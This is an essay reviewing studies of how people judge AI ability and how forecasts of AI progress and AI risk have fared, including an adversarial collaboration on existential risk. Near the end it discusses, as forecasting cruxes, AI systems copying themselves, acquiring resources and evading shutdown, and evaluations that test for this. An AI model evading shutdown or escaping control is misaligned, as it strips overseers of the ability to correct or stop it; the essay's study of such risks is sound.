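People who generalize badly may get worse results from a better model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Someone who recognizes the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and every answer will be right. If they see the second model do multivariable calculus, conclude that it can do any mathematics, and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

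One study compared eight language models, up to GPT-4, by how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. GPT-4 did best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when mistakes were so serious that a user would want to be 99% confident in the model's answer. In that case it scored 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392.

That is weaker evidence than it may seem. The trained model predicted people's expectations, and nobody chose tasks for GPT-4. With mistakes penalized this heavily, the score almost entirely measures how much people would have doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong, and the best and worst models were only about a percentage point apart. The score also averages over each model's wrong answers, so it doesn't reflect how many there were. A model that makes half as many mistakes could do much less harm even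 if people trust each mistake slightly more. On another measure in the paper, GPT-4 was still the best of the eight models for users who wanted 95% confidence.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model that suggests another way the problem could arise. In the model, workers who overrate an AI put too little effort into each project, and over some range, a larger AI worsens this shortfall faster than it improves the work. If workers underrate the AI, a larger one still helps, but by less. The model can't establish whether real workers behave this way.

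### Expecting one ability behind every task

People seemed much more willing to generalize in an experiment by Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of the participants then learned the real scores. The researchers had picked AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners, so participants who judged only by results should have rated AI and human partners about equally.

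On average, people who never learned the scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. People who did learn the scores expected an AI's abilities on the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the real correlations were similar for AIs and people.

As a result, some of their estimates moved in the wrong direction. People with a weak AI partner were too optimistic about it overall, but too pessimistic about its mathematics and knowledge of video games. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics, including the two that should have gone up. They learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but even at the end their estimates were too close to its overall average.

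*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that expectations also carry over between less similar tasks. In the experiment, 240 people used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Participants made ten attempts at each task and saw the correct answer after each attempt. Those who finished one task with a ten-point higher estimate of the assistant's accuracy typically began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

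Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational person would judge AI afresh on each task. That seems too strict. Epoch AI found that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so it is sensible to generalize somewhat from one task to another. But people can generalize too much. Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. If people treat chatbots this way, a bad experience with a free voice assistant could make them less willing to use a coding agent that has little in common with it.

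### Judging AI by what people find hard

How much people learn from a success or failure also depends on how hard they think the task is. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% of them right, and did about as well on problems that people find hard as on those they find easy. But participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. They raised their estimates more after seeing it solve a problem that is hard for people, and lowered them more after seeing it fail one that is easy for people.

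It is sensible to judge how a student will do on unseen problems from the ones they have already tried, since someone who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus. The same method misled people about ChatGPT because how hard a problem was for humans didn't predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

The same habit may explain the results of a field experiment in which 905 parents and expectant parents read useless answers that a parenting chatbot had given in real conversations. Some participants saw understandable mistakes, and others saw stranger ones. If a user asked which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it would be an understandable mistake, and a recommendation of baby food would be a strange one. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, but trust fell 75% more among participants who saw the strange mistakes. Only 39% of them chose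 a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

A later experiment only partly supports this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. More errors reduced the average bid from 27 cents to 21. But errors on simple diagrams reduced it by only about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

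Two details are still compatible with the earlier finding. Errors on simple diagrams lowered people's opinion of AI's general usefulness slightly more, and people who rarely follow news or other content about AI may have reacted more strongly to such errors, though Anthis and colleagues found this only in an exploratory analysis. Perhaps those who do follow it have learned that AI can fail at easy things. Even experts need to learn this, because according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers who see a language model answer like a person may wrongly expect it to generalize to related tasks as a person would.

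### From single results to a verdict on AI

If most results don't change what people expect of AI on other tasks, a programmer could watch AI fix a hundred bugs and still not know whether it can write an essay. It would then be unclear how he forms an opinion of AI as a whole.

The apparent conflict comes partly from the choice of tasks. Two questions picked at random from 79 types of task will usually have little in common, while the four topics in the study by Kelly and colleagues were all trivia. Dreyfuss and Raux similarly suggest that people see ability in mathematics as related to ability in physics but not to ability in literature.

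Changes that are too small to report after one answer can also add up. Suppose the programmer thinks AI has a 50% chance of success at both coding and essays, and his belief about coding follows a Beta(10,10) distribution. When his estimate for coding changes, his estimate for essays changes by a third as much, which is about the fraction Biswas and colleagues found. One success at coding raises his estimate for coding to 52% and his estimate for essays by less than a point. In a survey, he would probably say that nothing had changed. After a hundred successes in a row, his estimates are 92% for coding and 64% for essays. Nobody has tested whether people keep track of such small changes, but the results of Vafa and colleagues don't rule it out.

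These results count against the idea that people have only one overall rating of AI, because then every answer would change their expectations for every task. A looser version fits both sets of results, in which people have separate expectations for different tasks but adjust them towards an overall impression.

Alternatively, people may judge unseen tasks from a few striking cases. The parents' reactions suggest that one strange failure can change someone's mind more than dozens of routine successes. This could explain why some people dismiss AI so quickly. It could also explain sudden enthusiasm, because Dreyfuss and Raux found that the difficulty of a task mattered even more after a success than after a failure. But people in the diagram experiment cared much more about how many errors the AI made than about which diagrams it got wrong, which is a reason for caution about this explanation.

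Many people, though, have no results of their own to generalize from. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have heard that AI "can't reason" or that it will soon replace programmers. Such a claim is someone else's generalization, and the listener doesn't know which tasks it was based on. None of these experiments tested how people use judgments they hear from others.

The sampling hypothesis tends to leave out the possibility that people judge AI in general from the few tasks they know, without holding mistaken beliefs about other tasks. Vafa and colleagues asked about specific questions, not about AI in general. The programmer may say he doesn't know whether AI can write a good essay, but if someone asks him whether AI is overhyped, he may answer from his experience with code because that is what comes to mind. Much of the disagreement might disappear if people discussed one task at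 a time.

The evidence is strongest that people judge unseen tasks from a loose overall impression, because Kelly et al. and Biswas et al. both observed people applying expectations from one task to another. But the people in these studies had used an AI for only a short session. Reports from others and a few striking cases probably matter more for people who hardly use AI.

### Forgetting how the sample came about

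People could avoid many of these mistakes by asking how their evidence reached them. The social psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued in *Beware of Samples!* (2000) that they rarely do. He thought people are often good at summarizing the cases they see but bad at allowing for how those cases were selected.

One of his examples is breast cancer screening. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the women screened have cancer, and that the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it. A student reads the files of 50 women with cancer and 50 without. She finds about 45 positive tests, 40 of them from women with cancer, and concludes that a positive test means an 89% chance of cancer. Among all the women screened, the chance is about 7%. She summarized the files correctly but forgot that half of them were chosen because the women had cancer.

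Viral AI failures can mislead people in a similar way. If people ask chatbots a hundred million simple questions a day and one answer in ten thousand is absurd, there are 10,000 absurd answers a day to post. If only one in a million is absurd, there are still a hundred. Someone who sees five a day learns that such failures happen, but almost nothing about how often. People are also likely to post failures on tasks that anyone could do, and Dreyfuss and Raux found that these failures damage people's opinion of AI the most. A company's demonstrations have the opposite bias, because the company chooses what to show.

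People also select their own evidence, for example when they give up on AI after a bad start and never see it improve. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people each decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to AI, and saw only the result of the option they chose. The best policy was to give AI the problems that people found hard and give people the easy ones. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up giving it both kinds, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". Someone who rarely chose AI for the easy problems would have had little chance to learn how it did on them.

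These experiments show that people generalize too much from some results. They don't show directly that people ignore selection, because none of them gave two groups the same results and told only one group that someone had selected those results. The claim that people fail to correct for selection therefore rests mostly on psychological research about other topics.

### The same experience and opposite conclusions

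Two people who have seen the same tasks can react to new evidence in opposite ways. Suppose two programmers watch the same agent write code and wonder whether it could organize a conference. Each time the agent succeeds at coding, one becomes more confident that it could, while the other becomes less confident because he thinks its developers must have concentrated on code and neglected everything else. The sampling hypothesis can't explain this disagreement, because the programmers differ only in how they generalize from what they saw.

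*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this case. In it, 300 people made economic choices, such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. Everyone saw the same problems and the same instructions to the AI, and nobody saw any of its choices. On every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individual predictions varied widely and were highly correlated with people's own choices, with more generous people expecting a more generous AI.

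However, people may not judge AI's abilities this way. Kelly and colleagues found that people who thought they had done badly on a set of trivia questions also expected other people to do worse, but lowered their expectations of AI much less. Programmers' own strengths may therefore have little effect on what they think AI can do. In another study, He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted its choices better, so using it more may not be enough to correct a bad generalization rule.

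When people have seen different tasks, how much they disagree also depends on how they generalize to tasks they haven't seen. Suppose AI succeeds on 90% of checkable tasks and 30% of open-ended ones, and people want to estimate its success rate on an even mixture of the two. Each person has seen many tasks of one kind and none of the other. Some assume that AI does equally well on both kinds. Others guess 50% for the kind they haven't seen, regardless of how AI did on the other.

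| Tasks seen | Assumes both kinds are alike | Guesses 50% for the unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| Only checkable | 90% | 70% |
| Only open-ended | 30% | 40% |

The right answer is 60%. Two people who have seen different tasks disagree by 60 points if both assume that all tasks are alike, but by only 30 if both keep to the cautious guess. Two people who have both seen only checkable tasks disagree by 20 points if they use different rules. In this example, samples matter more than rules, but half of the 60-point gap depends on both people assuming that all tasks are alike. The sampling hypothesis therefore doesn't fully explain that gap, even though the two people differ only in what they have seen.

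How much this weakens the hypothesis depends on how much people's rules differ, which the experiments don't show very well. Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalize on average. For each of the 492 pairs in their final set, they asked at least eight people and kept only the majority's response, which removed any differences between those people. If nearly everyone generalizes similarly, cases like the two programmers are rare, and differences in what people have seen could still explain most disagreements about what AI can do now.

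People could also replace their personal rules with a better one. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes measuring an AI system's underlying abilities and comparing them with what a new task demands, just as we would expect an athlete who can jump two metres to fail at three. If the two programmers agreed on which abilities organizing the conference requires, they could base their prediction on such a profile instead of their intuitions.

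## What scored forecasts of AI progress show

People who argue about whether AI is overhyped may have different tasks in mind. Forecasting questions mostly avoid this problem because they name the task. If two people predict different years for AI's first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, they are thinking of the same task, so they must have seen different evidence, started with different expectations, or disagree about what today's results imply for later years.

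Scored forecasts are biased towards checkable tasks. Researchers can score a forecast only if the outcome is unambiguous, so most questions concern benchmarks, competitions, dates or money. A forecaster with an excellent record on these questions has shown good judgement about checkable tasks, but might still be wrong about open-ended ones.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute took them through four stages of deliberation and rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

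By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

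| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. Someone who trusted the groups equally in 2022 should now trust the experts more about AI benchmarks. Language models improving faster than expected probably caused all four outcomes, so the outcomes amount to little more than a single surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

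The experts' lead on AI didn't make them better forecasters overall. Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks, so this result doesn't show that people should use such simple rules to forecast AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

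### Had the experts seen more, or did they expect more?

Experts may have forecast AI progress better because they had seen more of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the tournament ended, so most superforecasters had probably never used a capable chatbot, while many AI experts worked with language models. But experts might also have expected faster change all along, and the results in the table above fit either explanation.

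On the climate technology questions, by contrast, the experts' optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. If experts generally expect their own field to move quickly, their forecasts will be more accurate than superforecasters' when it does and less accurate when it stalls, even if they have no better evidence.

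This pattern fits the prior hypothesis, but sampling could also produce it. People who work on hydrogen may see many promising pilot plants and few cancelled projects, just as AI researchers see the newest models. The climate results show that the experts' optimism wasn't reliable, but not where it came from.

The tournament's design makes its results hard to explain with a simple version of the sampling hypothesis. The experts' written reasons should have passed on some of what they had seen, and superforecasters had until the end of October to read them and revise their forecasts. Experts still thought the AI outcomes were two to four times as likely as superforecasters did. However, superforecasters may have been unable to tell how much evidence was behind the experts' reasons, which is the difficulty in Aumann's coin example.

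So the tournament can't separate the two explanations. That would require comparing experts who had similar expectations beforehand but had used different AI systems, which isn't possible with scores for whole groups.

The scores also can't settle arguments about the distant future. The institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about existential risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Forecasters who had been equally accurate about the near future could therefore hold very different views of the long-run danger, and the institute later studied this disagreement in an adversarial collaboration. An earlier test will come in 2030, the deadline for a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

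### Different professions, similar forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly asked the same people questions about AI since June 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the expert panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

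These professions presumably see AI do different things. If what they saw strongly influenced their forecasts, computer scientists and industry staff should have expected faster progress than economists. The institute compared pairs of expert groups 408 times and found 32 statistically significant differences, while chance alone would produce about 20.

This is some of the best evidence against a simple sampling hypothesis, but it has gaps. Only 20 of the industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so a difference between people with access to unreleased models and everyone else could easily go undetected. Profession is also a crude measure of what a person has seen, because economists who agree to forecast AI every month are probably unusually interested in it and may read about the same benchmark results as the computer scientists.

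Experts on the panel still disagreed widely. A quarter of them thought there was at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. Their profession apparently doesn't explain much of this disagreement.

### How the panel changed its mind

LEAP is most useful when it repeats a question. Its respondents forecast how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They used a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the average levels.

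| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gap between experts and the public | 0.68 | 0.81 | +0.13 |

Superforecasters moved about halfway to the experts, while the public fell further behind. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

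The sampling hypothesis could naturally explain this. The coding agents that impressed Fowler and Karpathy appeared between the two surveys. Superforecasters who answer questions about AI every month would have had good reason to try them, or at least to read about them carefully. Most of the public didn't pay for such agents or have any use for them. On this account, superforecasters and experts came to share more of their evidence, while the public was still judging AI from an older sample.

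The prior hypothesis can also explain the numbers if the public holds its views more firmly than experts do. As an invented example, suppose an expert starts with a Beta(5,5) prior for AI's success rate, which gives an estimate of 50%, and a member of the public starts with Beta(40,60), which gives 40%. After both watch AI succeed on 18 of the same 20 tasks, the expert's estimate rises to 77% and the other person's to 48%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 28. The gap would shrink again with enough further evidence, but nine months may not be long enough.

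Superforecasters had another reason to raise their forecasts between the two surveys. In September 2025, the institute published its scoring of the 2022 tournament, which showed that superforecasters as a group had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance. A superforecaster who learned this could reasonably have raised every forecast about AI without seeing AI attempt any new task. They would have changed their generalization rule in response to evidence about forecasters.

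None of these changes is large. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. So after nine months of the same public news about AI, nearly as many people had become much less impressed as much more impressed. Careless answering may explain some of this, but the panel's members don't all seem to be catching up with the same facts. The question is also about AI's effects on society, which the sampling hypothesis can explain least.

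### Where forecasts of the same benchmark diverge

The same survey asked about METR's time horizons, this time at 80% reliability. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The three groups expected similar progress by the end of 2026 but gave very different dates for when the longest horizon would reach eight hours.

| Median forecast | End of 2026 | Year of an eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
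| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The public expected the horizon to double from 1.5 hours to 3 in a little over eight months. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. If the horizon kept growing at the pace each of the three groups expected for the rest of 2026, it would reach eight hours between September and December 2027. The median member of the public expected reaching eight hours to take about nine years longer.

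The median answers to two questions can come from different people, so perhaps nobody held exactly this combination of views. But the pattern is hard to attribute to different task samples, because people who had seen very different things gave nearly the same short-run forecast. They disagreed about whether the trend would last, which depends on a generalization rule about how this year's progress carries over to later years.

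Superforecasters also expected the eight-hour horizon sooner than experts did, reversing the pattern of 2022. On 8 May, while people were still submitting forecasts, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of 2026 and came close to the forecasts of the superforecasters and experts.

Forecasts in an earlier LEAP survey were clearly too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, and that several earlier models had each solved one,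 for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The improvement was real, but on a test this short, solving a few more problems can make a forecast look very wrong.

### Tasks or occupations

Naming the task removes confusion only if the task is specific. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly asked AI researchers to forecast much broader milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047. The chance that all occupations would be fully automatable didn't reach 50% until 2116.

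The two dates are 69 years apart, although the milestones should be close together. If machines can do every task better than people, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't take over. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the difference, because the second question was about whether automation would be possible. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart.

"Every task" may make people think of proofs and programs, while "all occupations" may make them think of nurses, electricians and judges. If so, researchers were generalizing from whichever examples came to mind, and changing a few words in the question changed which tasks they thought of. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, and people may just be bad at predicting when such distant events will happen. Still, two people with the same views could seem to disagree by decades because one was thinking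 about tasks and the other about jobs.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the series' newer survey, from 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The median researcher in that survey expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, settled one of those problems in November 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

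On LEAP's version of that question, the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did, so the people who had seen the least of AI made the better forecast. They may just not have known how hard these problems are. A good score on a few questions doesn't prove that a forecaster had the better sample, because people can be right for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

### Todd's scorecard

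In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, compared a year and a half of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most and that experts had done somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and things they said would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

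This ranking is roughly what the sampling hypothesis predicts, since company leaders see the newest models first and the public sees them last. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to start an AI company, so differences in prior beliefs would produce the same ranking.

Todd's own mistakes are more informative because he explains them. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He had followed AI closely for years, so lack of exposure probably doesn't explain the error. He says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

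The second mistake can produce large disagreements between people who have seen the same scores. Suppose two people watch a model family go from 2% to 4% in six months, and later from 5% to 10%. One expects about five more points every six months, and the other expects the score to keep doubling. The first therefore forecasts 25% after eighteen months, and the second forecasts 80%. They need to discuss how benchmark scores usually grow to understand each other's forecasts, but they don't need to see more tasks.

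Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries than there turned out to be. He was cautious about generalizing from one kind of task to another, as the sampling hypothesis suggests people should be, but in this case it made him less accurate. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so people who were badly wrong about mathematics could still have been right about the economy. Someone who judges AI progress by its economic effects could accept every number in Todd's scorecard and still think that AI had been overhyped.

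The results also depend on which forecasts are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is anonymous and five forecasts are very few, but its focus on prominent predictions is enough to explain why it reached nearly the opposite verdict. Bold claims attract attention, and many of them are bold because they set an early deadline. A reader who knows forecasts mainly from headlines will think that AI keeps disappointing its supporters, while a member of LEAP has repeatedly seen benchmark scores beat the median forecast.

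*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI automates its own development during 2027, falls somewhere between these two collections. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, something expected to take a year took about eighteen months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

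### The November 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project regularly publishes revised forecasts, so readers can see what changes its researchers' minds. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The researchers cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and how impressive they found Anthropic's Opus 4.6. By August they had new methods, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

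Less than three months later, they made a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such a system only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

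The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it has historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast was a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The sampling hypothesis fits this episode quite well. Outsiders can't watch Anthropic's researchers work, and a report on what was happening there moved forecasts by more than a year. But people who already thought AI could soon automate its own development had the most reason to treat the estimate as decisive. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, so someone with different expectations could read the same report and wait for a better measurement.

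Lifland and colleagues also show that two methods of extrapolation can give dates more than a year apart from much the same evidence. One method extends the growth in the speed-up that employees report from AI, and gives mid-2028. The other keeps only the runs of the group's existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, and gives a median of February 2027.

Later in November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Most experts have expected much later dates. In the spring, LEAP asked when a majority of its panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that can outperform a professional in the top 10% at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 if it happens this century at all.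 Waiting for a panel to agree adds some delay, but surely not decades. LEAP repeats its questions, so it could ask the same experts again now that METR's estimate is public. If many of them move their forecasts to the 2030s, they had mostly been missing evidence. If they have read the estimate and stay near 2050, they probably disagree with Lifland and colleagues about what faster research at one AI company implies for everyone else's work.

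## What happens when opponents work through the same evidence

When two experts have read the same report and still disagree, it is hard to know how seriously either considered the other's view. This is easier to judge in an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design and carry out together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 on the risk that AI will destroy humanity, as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a journal version followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The project is the strongest evidence for the prior hypothesis, because the participants spent eight weeks on each other's arguments and hardly changed their minds.

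### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI.

The participants argued about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent in which both had to summarize the other's position. The sceptics also read the main arguments for concern and could question outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median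 concerned participant spent 31.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and they would have seen the reaction to it without joining the project.

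One sceptic raised his estimate tenfold, from one in a hundred million to one in ten million, without learning anything new about AI. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance he would change his forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, so he raised it straight away.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each group could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

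### Scoring a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. Nearly all of these questions would be answered by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each one by its value of information, which measures how much a person can expect to learn from the answer. A shocking answer adds little to the score if the person is almost sure it won't be the true one.

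In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%, so if AI doesn't show this by 2030, she should lower her estimate to (20 − 0.35 × 28)/0.65, or 15.7%.

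The value of information is the improvement Alice expects in her logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. A perfect forecast scores zero, and every other forecast scores less. In base-10 logarithms, her expected score is now 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.8 × log 0.8, or −0.2173. Knowing the answer to the crux would raise her expected score to −0.2128, so the crux's value of information is the difference, 0.0045. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth the full 0.2173, so the crux is worth about 2% as much.

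That is a low score for a question about such alarming abilities, but the concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes scored about the same. When Rosenberg and colleagues instead used the best question for each participant, the median was 5.3% of a crystal ball for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

### Why one of the best cruxes closed only 5% of the gap

Two people can learn a lot from the answer to a question without coming any closer to agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated how much each answer would change the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median pair on this question were participants with the aliases Blake and Yael.

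| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the abilities a 15% chance and Yael gave them 31.5%. The calculation uses a compromise of about 22%, which makes the plain weighted average of the two possible gaps 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and get 21.5 points, about 5% less than the original gap.

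Blake and Yael would both become more worried if evaluators found the abilities and less worried if they didn't, but Yael's worry would change much more. The expected gap between them shrinks only because the evaluators will probably find nothing, in which case Yael will become a little less worried.

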